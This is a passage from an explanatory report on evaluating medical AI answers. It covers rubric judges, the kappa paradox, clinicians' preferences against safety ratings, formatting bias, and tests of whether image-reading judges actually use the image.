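1. Qwen3-32B, the open model behind PrecepTron, reads both halves. It writes a question that a doctor could answer from the first half, a reference answer that at least one later event supports, and a rubric for that patient.
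2. The solver sees the question and the first half only.
3. Qwen3-32B grades the solver's answer against the rubric.

A question might be whether a patient's poor kidney function requires a different dose of vancomycin, an antibiotic. The second half of the record shows whether the team changed the dose.

Nagar and colleagues use HealthBench's scoring formula but limit each answer's score to between 0 and 1. An answer whose penalties outweigh its points therefore scores 0, the same as a blank answer. If Answer B in the battery example met only the last criterion, it would score 0 under their version and −0.40 under HealthBench.

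This method doesn't need physicians to agree, but the care a patient received was not necessarily the best care. Nagar and colleagues left out patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so that the record would show successful treatment. Some of the remaining patients may have recovered despite a poor decision, and others would have done equally well on a different treatment. A solver can lose points for recommending that different treatment. Leaving out the bad outcomes also removes many of the cases that would most clearly show that a decision was wrong.

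Later evidence is a more convincing check on a diagnosis than on a treatment, because a biopsy or an operation can show what the patient had. *InclusionMed* includes such a test, with 312 published hospital cases and their final diagnoses. The record shows the result of the treatment a patient received, but not what would have happened with the alternatives.

Nagar and colleagues also tested their own model, CLR-voyance-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. It scored 84.9% on their test and GPT-5 scored 77.8%, but it had an advantage because they had trained it on scores from the same kind of rubric. Its lead was largest on completeness, 81% to 60%, while GPT-5 did slightly better on communication and following instructions.

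### Do physicians accept these rubrics?

Two orthopaedic surgeons checked the method on spine cases, and two family doctors checked it on obesity cases. They first edited each rubric with CLR-voyance's answer hidden, then saw the answer and graded it against the edited rubric. They could still change the rubric before submitting their grades, so the answer may have influenced some of the criteria. The surgeons rejected 17% of the criteria as unsuitable and the family doctors rejected 6%.

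The physicians agreed well on whether an answer met a criterion, with a kappa of 0.70. Qwen3-32B agreed with them on 76.7% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.42. Nagar and colleagues call the 0.42 "substantial" agreement and cite the usual scale, by statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, but on that scale 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and "substantial" starts at 0.61. Borgohain and Mariathas use the same scale and call a kappa of 0.43 moderate.

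The judge did best on accuracy (0.53) and worst on communication (0.24). Its total scores for answers had a correlation of only 0.48 with the physicians'. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and MedGemma-27B, an open medical model, had kappas within about 0.02 of Qwen3-32B's.

Qwen3-32B's macro F1 in *CLR-voyance* is 0.709, the same as GPT-4.1's on HealthBench, but Qwen3-32B has more room to improve. HealthBench's disagreement rate implies a kappa between physicians of about 0.37, so its judge had an unreliable standard to match. In *CLR-voyance*, the kappa between physicians was 0.70 on the same kind of verdict, so their disagreement can't explain most of the judge's shortfall.

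### Surgeons and family doctors want different answers

The physicians also compared whole answers in pairs without knowing which model had written each one. The table shows how often they preferred CLR-voyance-8B.

| Compared with | Spine surgeons | Family doctors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 48.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, an open medical model | 94.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, the model before training | 89.5% | 62.7% |

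Averaging the two groups' results against GPT-5 would give 67%, which matches neither group's result. A judge trained on the pooled labels would learn preferences that no one in the study had. But each group had two physicians and different patients, so the gap may reflect the individual physicians or their cases as much as their specialties.

The physicians' comments suggest one reason they disagreed. CLR-voyance's answers averaged about 8,300 characters and GPT-5's about 3,000. One surgeon welcomed the thoroughness because "missing something is medical negligence". The family doctors wanted the conclusion first and objected to long lists of tests that a clinic with limited resources couldn't afford. When both surgeons chose the same answer, it was the longer one 98.7% of the time. When the family doctors agreed on a choice between CLR-voyance and GPT-5, they picked the longer answer 37%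 of the time.

The surgeons also decided quickly, with median times of 13 and 18 seconds per case, compared with 35 and 55 for the family doctors. An answer of 8,300 characters is about 1,300 words and takes several minutes to read. If the timings are right, some of the surgeons' choices probably reflect how the answer looked more than its medical content.

The family doctors agreed much more when they used a rubric. When choosing the better answer, they agreed 47% of the time, with a kappa of 0.05. When checking criteria, they reached a kappa of 0.66. Doctors can agree much more easily on whether an answer mentions kidney function than on whether it is better overall. But this agreement doesn't show that the rubric contains the right criteria or gives enough weight to the important ones.

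### How 78% agreement can come with a kappa below zero

The surgeons' kappa for choosing the better answer was just as low, at 0.03, even though they agreed 78% of the time. As Nagar and colleagues note, this is the kappa paradox, which arises when nearly all verdicts fall into one category, making chance agreement very high.

The same thing happened when they tested five models as judges on the pairs for which both physicians had made the same choice.

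| Judge | Agreement: spine | Agreement: obesity | Kappa: spine | Kappa: obesity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 78.4% | 85.0% | −0.03 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.9% | 85.7% | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.5% | 84.2% | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.4% | 78.2% | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | 43.2% | 69.2% | 0.02 | 0.40 |

On the spine cases, the judge with the highest agreement has the lowest kappa. The printed percentages fit 74 pairs, and the surgeons seem to have preferred CLR-voyance in 73 of them. These counts reproduce MedGemma's result:

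| | Surgeons: CLR-voyance | Surgeons: other model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma: CLR-voyance | 58 | 1 | 59 |
| MedGemma: other model | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 73 | 1 | 74 |

The observed agreement is 58/74, or 0.784. The agreement expected by chance is (59 × 73 + 15 × 1)/74², or 0.789. Kappa is therefore (0.784 − 0.789)/(1 − 0.789), which is −0.03.

The calculation also reproduces the other four kappas if each of those judges chose correctly on the one exceptional pair. So MedGemma's kappa is negative and theirs are positive because of that single pair. If MedGemma had got that pair right and one more of the other pairs wrong, its agreement would still have been 78.4%, but its kappa would have risen to about 0.09.

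The 78.4% isn't impressive either. A program that always picked CLR-voyance would have agreed with the surgeons on 73 of the 74 pairs, or 98.6%, with a kappa of 0. Neither statistic can show whether a judge recognises good answers if one model wrote nearly all the preferred ones. The obesity cases are a better test because the doctors' choices were more evenly spread. In those cases, agreement and kappa rank the judges in almost the same order.

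Anyone reporting a judge's agreement should also publish the table of counts and the score of a program that always gives the most common verdict. A better test set would include enough pairs in which the model that is usually weaker wrote the better answer.

### Did GPT-5 favour its own answers?

Nagar and colleagues report that GPT-5 had a self-preference rate of 100% on the spine cases. It chose its own answer over CLR-voyance's every time, while the surgeons always preferred CLR-voyance's. The percentages for this comparison are consistent with a sample of 22 pairs.

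| Judge | Times it chose GPT-5's answer, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 19 |
| MedGemma-27B | 13 |

GPT-5 may have favoured its own answers slightly, but that doesn't explain most of the 100%, because the other judges usually chose those answers too. Any similar bias in Qwen3-32B would more likely favour CLR-voyance, which Nagar and colleagues built from a smaller model of the same family. When comparing GPT-5 with CLR-voyance on the obesity cases, GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B each agreed with the doctors 72% of the time.

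GPT-5 chose its own answers only two more times than GPT-4.1 chose them, a difference far too small to show self-preference. GPT-4.1 also comes from OpenAI and might favor the same kinds of answers as GPT-5, but that can't explain Qwen3-32B's choices. The result therefore doesn't contradict the GRAND-ROUNDS study, which found no systematic self-preference in GPT-5.

It is also possible that the judges were right about some of these pairs. All five usually chose GPT-5's answer, and the two surgeons they disagreed with decided in seconds and nearly always chose the longer text. The surgeons had edited rubrics for cases from the same set, so a third surgeon could use similar rubrics to check which answer in each pair met more of the criteria.

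## Does the answer that clinicians prefer tend to be the safer one?

Most reward models learn from preference pairs, which record only which answer was preferred. If clinicians pick an answer because it is clearer, the reward model learns to score clearer answers higher. If they overlook a missing warning, nothing in the label corrects the mistake. Preferences would still be a sound basis for training if clinicians usually preferred the safer answer. In single comparisons, they rarely choose an answer that they themselves rate as less safe, but a ranking of models built from those choices can still put a riskier model first.

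### Votes and safety ratings from the same clinicians

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' preferences with their safety ratings. The data come from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians grade AI answers. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries chose between two answers 26,804 times, without knowing which of 13 models had written them. The questions covered 76 specialties and ranged from one-line queries to detailed case descriptions.

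Clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. The study concentrates on harmlessness (the answer avoids dangerous recommendations) and accuracy (it is factually correct and follows current guidelines). A score of −1 means that the answer could mislead, and −2 that it is dangerous or seriously misleading. Elhassan and colleagues count both as failures. They ranked the models by preference with the Bradley-Terry formula, and these are some of the results:

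| Rank by preference | Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| 3 | DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| 11 | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| 12 | GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

GPT-OSS-120B, the model clinicians liked most, failed on harmlessness two and a half times as often as the runner-up. Llama 3.3 70B had one of the lowest failure rates but ranked second to last in clinicians' preferences. Average harmlessness ratings would hardly have revealed GPT-OSS-120B's higher failure rate, because it averaged 0.82 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.92 on a scale from −2 to +2.

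GPT-OSS-120B's lead in preference is also very small. A difference of 0.09 means that clinicians would choose its answer over Gemini 2.5 Flash's about 52% of the time, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap. A hospital that chose GPT-OSS-120B might take on much more risk for almost no gain in clinician preference.

### The models did not answer the same questions

Clinicians in different specialties tested different models, which weakens the leaderboard as evidence. Five of the 12 models in the published table also read ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Those five have accuracy failure rates between 26% and 42%, while none of the other seven exceeds 18.4%. GPT-4o is one of the five, so its 35.4% rate partly reflects harder tasks.

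Clinicians rated 86.9% of the 1,226 ECG answers as failures on accuracy and 24.4% as failures on harmlessness, and 89.9% failed on at least one of the two. Elhassan and colleagues call everything in that 89.9% "dangerous", although most of the inaccurate readings did not fail on harmlessness. Their table of individual models lists lower ECG failure rates, from 34.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 53.3% for GPT-4o. They don't explain the difference, but the lower figures may pool several criteria.

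Failure rates on text questions also varied by subject. Answers about pathology failed 38.2% of the time, and answers about endocrinology 0.5%. None of the 41 answers about general surgery failed, but with so few answers the true rate could be as high as 7%.

When models answer questions of different difficulty, a preference ranking can differ from a safety ranking even if every clinician always picks the safer answer. Suppose model X answers 100 ECG questions and gets 40 wrong, while its opponents get 60 of the same questions wrong. Model Y answers 100 endocrinology questions and gets 5 wrong, while its opponents get 2 wrong. Clinicians who always choose the safer answer will put X above its opponents and Y below them, so X will tend to rank higher, even though its failure rate is eight times Y's. Each vote compares two models on the same question, so the question's difficulty cancels out,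 but a model's failure rate also depends on how hard its questions are.

Differences in the questions they answered could explain some of the contrast between GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither model read ECGs, but their questions may have come from different specialties. Having every model answer the same few hundred questions would show whether this matters.

Across all 12 models, the table gives a correlation of about −0.06 between preference score and harmlessness failures, which is practically none. With so few models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.6 and 0.5. The paper's figure shows −0.61. If that number compares failures with preference scores, models with higher preference scores tend to fail less often, the opposite of what the paper argues. The most cautious reading is that the leaderboard shows no clear relation.

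### Clinicians rarely vote against their own safety ratings

Analyzing individual votes avoids the problem of unequal questions. Elhassan and colleagues could compare the voter's ratings of the two answers for 5,168 votes, about a fifth of the total.

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated worse | Rated equal | Rated better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
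| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

Elhassan and colleagues add the first two columns and report that the chosen answer was no better in 39.0% to 46.0% of votes, depending on the criterion. In 19.8% of votes, it had no advantage on any criterion. They conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

The same results look more favourable when ties are excluded. When a clinician gave the two answers different harmlessness scores, they preferred the safer one 93% of the time (54 out of 58). When the accuracy scores differed, they preferred the more accurate answer 97% of the time. Most of the "no better" votes are ties, which are often no cause for concern, because a clinician choosing between two safe answers may sensibly prefer the clearer one.

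But some ties may be between two dangerous answers. These invented pairs show how much a vote can leave out:

| Harmlessness of A and B | Vote | How the study counts it |
|---|---|---|
| +2 and +2 | A | No better |
| −2 and −2 | A | No better |
| +1 and +2 | A | Worse |
| −2 and +2 | A | Worse |

All four votes give a reward model the same label, "A wins". The first vote is harmless and the third is nearly harmless. The second rewards a dangerous answer for its presentation, and the fourth rewards a dangerous answer over a safe one. The published rates don't show how many votes were of each kind. About 206 votes went to the answer with the lower harmlessness score, but their number matters less than whether the score dropped from +2 to +1 or from +2 to −2.

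The 93% may also be too high, because the same person voted and gave the ratings. A clinician who likes an answer may rate it generously on everything, or adjust the ratings to fit the vote. Ratings by a second clinician who hadn't seen the vote would probably contradict the vote more often.

Ties on safety can also teach a reward model to favor some less safe answers, even if no clinician voted for one. When two answers are equally safe, other qualities decide the vote, so the model learns how much weight to give those qualities. Suppose it learns to give 1 point for each step of harmlessness and 0.8 for each step of clarity. An answer that is one step less safe but two steps clearer then scores 0.6 points higher, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that clinicians would prefer it 65% of the time. The clinicians may never have seen such a pair, and might have rejected the less safe answer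 if they had.

### How much of the preference is style?

Elhassan and colleagues next tried to predict the votes from three groups of features. The first was the ratings for accuracy and harmlessness. The second, the "surface" group, was the answer's length and the clinicians' ratings of its clarity and completeness. The third was whether the answer refused to help or sent the patient to urgent care.

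They measured each group's success with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model) / (log-likelihood of guessing)

A score of 0 means the features predict votes no better than guessing, and 1 means they predict perfectly. Because guessing gives each vote a probability of 50%, each score can be converted into the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to the clinician's actual choice.

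| Features | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of them | 0.731 | 83% |

Refusals had almost no effect, so clinicians don't seem to have marked models down for caution. The surface features predicted votes better than the safety ratings did in all six specialty groups the paper lists, with the largest gap in urology. But the overall difference, between 73% and 75%, is small, and the two sets of predictors overlap heavily. Adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises the score by about 0.14, and doing the reverse raises it by about 0.18. The remaining 0.41, more than half of the total, could be attributed to either set, because answers that clinicians rated as accurate also tended to be clear and complete.

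Calling completeness a "surface" feature is also misleading. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on 100 cases adapted from real requests by primary care doctors to specialists. Depending on the model, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The automated grader often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it, so the true share of omissions may be lower. Even so, a clinician who prefers the answer that mentions a necessary blood test is making a judgment about safety.

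Clarity also matters clinically, at least when a patient will read the answer. Length is the only one of the three surface features that is plainly superficial, and Elhassan and colleagues don't report how well length alone predicts the votes. Moving completeness to the safety group would probably reverse the result of their comparison.

### Bold text, lists and length

MedArena offers a cleaner test of style because it counts formatting directly. On this website, clinicians type in their own questions, compare answers from two randomly chosen models and vote for one, a tie or neither. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, analysed 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians on 12 models. Only about a third of the questions were about the kind of medical facts that exams test. Others were about how to treat a particular patient, explain a condition or write a letter to an insurer. Stanford HAI's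 *MedArena*, an earlier account of the project, reported over 1,200 votes by late April 2025, so the ranking mostly reflects models from before then.

To separate style from substance, the MedArena team added a style term to the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, which becomes:

(r_A − r_B) + Σ w × (style of A − style of B)

The sum covers length, headers, lists, bold text and citations, and each weight w measures how much that feature attracts votes. Bold text had a weight of 0.631. If two models are equally good, the formula predicts that a model using one standard deviation more bold text than the other will win 65% of the time. Lists had a weight of −0.399, so the same difference in lists would reduce a model's chances to 40%. The other three weights were too small to distinguish from zero.

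Preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for the rest. Length was no longer significant once the formula included the other features, perhaps because longer answers also contain more bold text. Length may still have an effect, since the confidence interval for its weight extends to 0.322, which would give the longer of two otherwise equal answers a 58% chance of being preferred.

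Correcting for style changed the ranking only slightly, and the ratings before and after had a correlation of 0.96. But at the top, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from second to first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points, the most of any model in the table, but stayed near the bottom. Formatting is therefore unlikely to make a weak model look strong, though it can decide the order of models with similar ratings.

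MedArena has no safety ratings, so its ranking measures which answers clinicians prefer, even after correction for style. The team acknowledges that clinicians may prefer persuasive answers that are wrong. Only 153 votes came with a reason. About a third of those reasons praised depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. Half of the comparisons took less than 55 seconds, which is hardly enough time to check two answers of about 600 words each.

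In MOOVE, too, the preferred answers were longer, and longer answers did worse on safety. Clinicians rated 49.7% of longer answers as failures on harmlessness, compared with 22.6% of shorter ones. These rates are hard to reconcile with the main table, where no model's failure rate exceeds 18.0%. The difference may also arise because difficult cases produce longer answers. But the ranking by preference matched the ranking by accuracy fairly well for short answers (a correlation of 0.62) and not at all for long ones (0.01). Perhaps clinicians find it harder to spot errors in a long answer.

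Replacing the clinicians with AI judges wouldn't remove the effect of length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examined AI judges' rankings of answers to the questions that Feng and colleagues collected. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after allowing for which model wrote it. In longer conversations, the gain reached 3 places. Some of the extra text may have been useful, so the gain may not all be bias.

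### When clinicians prefer the shorter answer

Clinicians differ in whether they favour longer answers. The two surgeons in *CLR-voyance* nearly always did, but the family doctors often didn't. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors revising AI answers to patients often tried to shorten them. They also left some advice alone because it was "not completely wrong", even when they would have advised something else. If a developer treated every unedited answer as one the doctor preferred, some of the training data would reflect fatigue or indifference instead.

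Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, found a gap between preferences and ratings in the opposite direction from MOOVE's. Nine eye doctors compared answers from Google's medical system AMIE with those of the ophthalmologists who had written the cases. AMIE scored higher on all five criteria. For example, 82.3% of its treatment plans got full marks, compared with 54.0% of the ophthalmologists' plans. But the raters preferred AMIE's answer only 52.7% of the time. Residents chose it in 67% of comparisons and consultants, the most senior group, in 36%.

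The rating scale may be partly to blame. It gave full marks for a "comprehensive and appropriate" set of tests or treatments and had no separate penalty for including too many. Several raters complained about this, and one asked for "more focused answers". Unnecessary tests can harm patients through false alarms and further procedures, so the consultants may have noticed a real fault that the scale did not measure. Preferences can help reveal what safety ratings leave out.

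### Changing the ranking to reflect safety

Elhassan and colleagues propose correcting the leaderboard by counting a clinician's vote for answer A as a win for B if the clinician rated B higher on harmlessness or accuracy. When they recalculated the ranking this way, several cautious models moved up and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down. The team says the new order still depends on the mix of questions, since the models hadn't answered the same ones.

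The correction is simple, but it can reverse a clinician's choice no matter which answer they prefer. Suppose answer A scores +1 on harmlessness and +2 on accuracy, while answer B scores +2 on harmlessness and +1 on accuracy. The rule changes a vote for A to B because B is safer, and a vote for B to A because A is more accurate. Putting harmlessness first and using accuracy only to break ties would avoid this.

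The correction also doesn't change any vote between answers with equal scores. If both answers score −2, the more polished one still wins, and a reward model trained on the corrected votes would still learn to favour it.

### Collecting safety ratings separately

A better remedy is to collect judgments of preference and safety separately from the start. One clinician chooses between the answers, and a second, who doesn't see that choice, rates each answer for harm on a fixed scale. The ratings distinguish two safe answers from two dangerous ones, which extra preference votes can't do. Feng and colleagues collected five separate comparisons, but none covered safety, and even a safety comparison can't show that both answers are unsafe.

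Rating every answer takes more work than voting. *NOHARM* reduced the work by having physicians rate possible actions instead of answers. Three physicians scored each of 4,249 actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for how harmful it would be to do it and to leave it out. An automated grader then checks which actions an answer recommends, so the same ratings can be reused for any new model. In a check on 1,410 labels, the grader agreed with physicians (weighted kappa 0.80) about as well as they agreed with one another (0.78).

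Developers then have to keep the two scores separate during training, because adding them together would again let a dangerous answer score well by being clear. *ProMedical* (2026) describes a medical reward model with a safety veto, so an answer that breaks a safety rule loses, however helpful it is. The veto works only if the model detects the violation. On a strict test of this, the reward model was right 77.39% of the time, close to GPT-5, while other open models scored below 70%.

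Rare dangers still need a separate check, because a few cases hardly affect an average. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) recommends checking whether models trained on clinical preferences conclude too early, escalate without justification or ask needless questions, and testing them on uncommon cases where a mistake would be serious. A developer could start with the votes in which clinicians preferred the answer they had rated more harmful. MOOVE has only about 206 such votes on harmlessness, so a small panel of physicians could read them all.

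## Can a judge check an answer against the image?

A judge can check a reading of a scan against the scan or against a trusted text, usually the radiologist's report. Med-RewardBench's judges see the image but have no reference text, while most judges of radiology reports have the reference text but don't see the image. A judge with neither has little chance of catching fluent misreadings, such as the many inaccurate ECG answers in MOOVE.

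Each set-up misses different errors. Suppose an X-ray shows a pneumothorax and a broken rib, but the radiologist's report mentions only the pneumothorax.

| The model's answer (invented example) | Judge with the report | Judge with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the pneumothorax | Can catch the error | Catches it only if it can see the pneumothorax |
| Misses the broken rib | Can't catch the error | Catches it only if it can see the fracture |
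| Correctly reports the broken rib | Probably marks it as a false finding | Gives credit if it can see the fracture |

A reference can also contain a false finding. If the radiologist mistook a skin fold for a pneumothorax, a judge given the report would penalize a model for not repeating the mistake.

### What a reference report can miss

Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) point out in *RadRef* that comparing two texts cannot reveal a finding that both omit. They also note that when a hospital uses AI to draft reports, the radiologist hasn't written one yet, so there is no reference when a check would be most useful.

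Even an accurate reference can distort the scores, because radiologists describe the same findings differently. One may list every normal structure, while another writes only "no acute abnormality". Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, had OpenAI's o3 rewrite reference reports in up to 12 styles without changing the medical content. Radiologists checked 480 of the rewrites and found that 98.8% would lead to the same clinical decisions as the originals.

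The new references changed the ranking of nine report-writing models. On RadCliQ-v1, a common metric, Libra ranked first and CheXOne third with the original references. With references that condensed the normal findings, CheXOne ranked first and Libra second. The models' reports were the same in both comparisons, so part of the score measured how closely a model's style matched the radiologist's. A hospital could reduce this problem by using references written in the style it wants its own reports to follow.

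Designers can also run a judge both with and without the reference answer. *MedGEN-Bench* (2025), a test of medical answers and images, does this with its judge prompt. The judge must cite concrete evidence in the image to give an answer about it 4 or 5 points out of 5. This requirement is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the judge looked at the image, because the judge could copy "opacity in the right lower lung" from the answer it is grading.

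### How an image-based judge can work

RadRef, the scorer that Schwartz and colleagues built, needs only the chest X-ray, the report and the reason for the examination. It works in three steps:

1. A medical model looks at the X-ray and answers two opposite questions about each of 69 findings, such as "Is there an effusion?" and "Is the chest free of effusion?" RadRef combines the answers into a belief, I, between 0 and 1. A model that says yes to both questions ends up near 0.5. Five free descriptions by another model can raise the belief if they keep mentioning the finding.
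2. A language model reads the report and marks each finding as present, absent or not mentioned.
3. RadRef compares the report with the beliefs.

The comparison uses the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts. Leaving a finding out counts as a forecast of 50%, which has a penalty of 0.25. Reporting it as present has an expected penalty of 1 − I, and reporting it as absent has one of I. The points for each finding are the improvement over leaving it out:

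- present: 0.25 − (1 − I) = I − 0.75
- absent: 0.25 − I
- not mentioned: 0

In one real case, the belief in a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) was 0.80. The radiologist reported it and gained 0.05, while the report-writing model MAIRA-2 omitted it and gained nothing. MAIRA-2 also lost 0.39 for reporting a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs), a finding with a belief of only 0.36. Both reports correctly ruled out a pneumothorax, which had a belief of 0.02, and each gained 0.23.

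RadRef then gives more weight to findings that are relevant to the examination and clear in the image, and scales the total. The radiologist's report scored 0.20 and MAIRA-2's 0.04. After weighting, the effusion counted for only 0.01 and the correct "no pneumothorax" for 0.08. Missing even an important finding therefore lowers the score little when the image model assigns it only moderate confidence.

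Schwartz and colleagues tested RadRef on ReXVal, a set of 50 chest X-rays with four candidate reports each. Six radiologists had counted the errors in each report. When RadRef scored two reports on the same X-ray differently, its ranking matched the radiologists' 73.1% of the time. GREEN, a language-model judge that counts errors against the reference report, reached 73.9%. RadFact, which checks whether the statements in one report follow from the other, reached 72.6%. On omissions alone, RadRef reached 70.2% and RadFact 55.8%.

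These results are encouraging for a scorer that never sees the reference. But RadRef gave different scores to only 61.8% of the pairs, and it doesn't check the side, severity or progression of a finding. A report that put the young man's pneumothorax on the left instead of the right would lose no points, but a doctor who trusted it might insert a drain in the wrong side of his chest.

### Does the judge use the image it receives?

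A judge can receive an image and still decide from the text, for example by picking the longer or more plausible answer. To find out whether it does, researchers can have it grade the same pairs with the image present, with the image removed and with another patient's image. These invented results show what they might find:

| Condition | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct image | 69% | 69% |
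| No image | 67% | 54% |
| Another patient's image | 66% | 48% |

Judges X and Y score equally well in the usual test, but X gets almost all its accuracy from the text. Y depends on the image, so it would be more useful for catching a fluent misreading. Swapping in another patient's X-ray is a useful addition to removing the image, because a judge may behave oddly when an expected image is missing, whereas another X-ray looks like a normal input. The swap is most informative when the new image makes the other answer correct, because a judge that uses the image should then change its choice.

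No published medical study appears to have run all three conditions on a judge and compared the accuracies. Med-RewardBench's 1,026 pairs would suit this experiment. Physicians would need to provide new labels only if the swaps are meant to reverse the right answer.

Schwartz and colleagues scored each report against another patient's X-ray in 20 random rearrangements. RadRef's agreement with the radiologists was 4.1 standard deviations higher with the correct X-rays than the average with the wrong ones, so the X-ray clearly affects the score. This is expected, since RadRef calculates its points from the image model's output. A chat model that reads the image and the report together can more easily base its score on the report alone.

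### A test that the text alone can't solve

Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, built the control into the test itself. Their checker, RAD-LINTER, is a small language model that reads a report alongside nine scores from an image classifier, one for each of nine findings. It must decide whether the report and the scores are consistent. The test crosses two real reports with two sets of scores from other patients, as in this example about atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung:

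| | High atelectasis score | Low atelectasis score |
|---|---|---|
| Report: "no atelectasis" | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Report: "atelectasis is present" | Consistent | Inconsistent |

In each group of four, every report and every set of scores is right once and wrong once. A checker that ignores either the report or the scores therefore gets exactly half of the answers right and never all four. RAD-LINTER got 98.5% of the individual answers right and all four right in 94.4% of the 131 groups. A program that looked for keywords and negations got 80.5% of the individual answers right and all four right in 56.5% of the groups.

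The numbers don't show how often RAD-LINTER would find real mistakes. It receives only the classifier's scores, not the image, and the test's correct answers came from automatic rules. If the classifier misses an effusion, RAD-LINTER can approve a report that also misses it. But the test design would work well for judges that read images directly. Cheng and colleagues adopted it after their earlier test, which used reports with inserted errors, proved solvable from the report alone. Other tests with inserted errors may have the same weakness.

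### When a low image score is a false alarm

Researchers have run more of these controls on general judges. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) replaced the images with blank ones, and the judges became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition. The images therefore usually helped, though the benefit can be small. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, cite an earlier study in which supplying the image raised judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench by less than 5%.

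Khanbayov and Kurban also tested nine judges by editing the image. They started with a piece of reasoning that contained one false claim about a picture, then edited the picture so that the claim became true. A judge that uses the picture should change its verdict. Their score is

VGS = (share of verdicts that change after this edit) − (share that change after a meaningless edit)

A judge scores 0 if it ignores the image or if it uses the image but can't detect the edit. To distinguish these cases, Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether the judge preferred correct reasoning to reasoning with a false visual claim when the image was unedited. If the two texts are equally plausible, a judge that ignores the image can't pick the correct one more than half the time.

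On one set of 22 science questions, Llama 3.2 Vision found the false claim every time when shown the unedited picture, but had a VGS of 0. A developer who saw only the VGS would have wrongly concluded that the model ignored pictures. Averaged over four data sets, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a VGS of 0.70 and found 87% of the false claims, while GPT-4o had a VGS of 0.43 and found 65%.

The same problem could arise with X-rays. If researchers paint a faint pneumothorax onto a normal X-ray and the judge doesn't change its verdict, the edit may have been too subtle for it to detect. They should also test whether the judge recognises real pneumothoraces in unedited X-rays. If it misses those as well, a hospital shouldn't rely on it, whatever the cause. The cause matters more to the developer, who would need to improve the judge's vision if it can't detect the finding, or change its training if it ignores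 the image.

Such controls already exist for medical solvers. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested models with the chest X-ray removed, replaced with random noise or an ordinary photograph, or swapped for an X-ray with the opposite answer. It sorted the models into those that use the image, those that ignore it and those that behave inconsistently. Many judges are also vision-language models, so a medical judge should have to pass a similar test before anyone relies on its grades.

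### How researchers test judges of radiology reports

Most research on radiology judges compares texts. An expert reads a candidate report beside the reference and counts errors in six categories: a false finding, a missing finding, the wrong location, the wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't mention, and a missing comparison. The expert counts clinically significant and insignificant errors separately. Researchers then compare the judge's counts or scores with the expert's. Because each category measures a difference from the reference, a finding that both reports miss doesn't count as an error.

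ReXVal, the most common test set, is small, and its candidate reports are real reports on other patients instead of AI output. RadEval has 148 chest X-rays with three candidate reports each, and experts counted the errors by category. RaTE-Eval covers nine types of imaging and 22 parts of the body. Experts gave each of 1,856 candidates a single score from 0 to 5.

In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (April 2026), Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues used the two newer sets to test judges beyond the chest X-ray. They also proposed VERT, a judge prompt that asks for the same error counts as GREEN plus an overall accuracy score between 0 and 1. On RaTE-Eval, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a Kendall's tau of 0.463 using VERT and 0.449 using GREEN.

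More elaborate methods often did worse. One prompt told the judge to count M matched findings, S significant errors and I insignificant errors, then calculate

score = M / (M + 2S + 0.5I)

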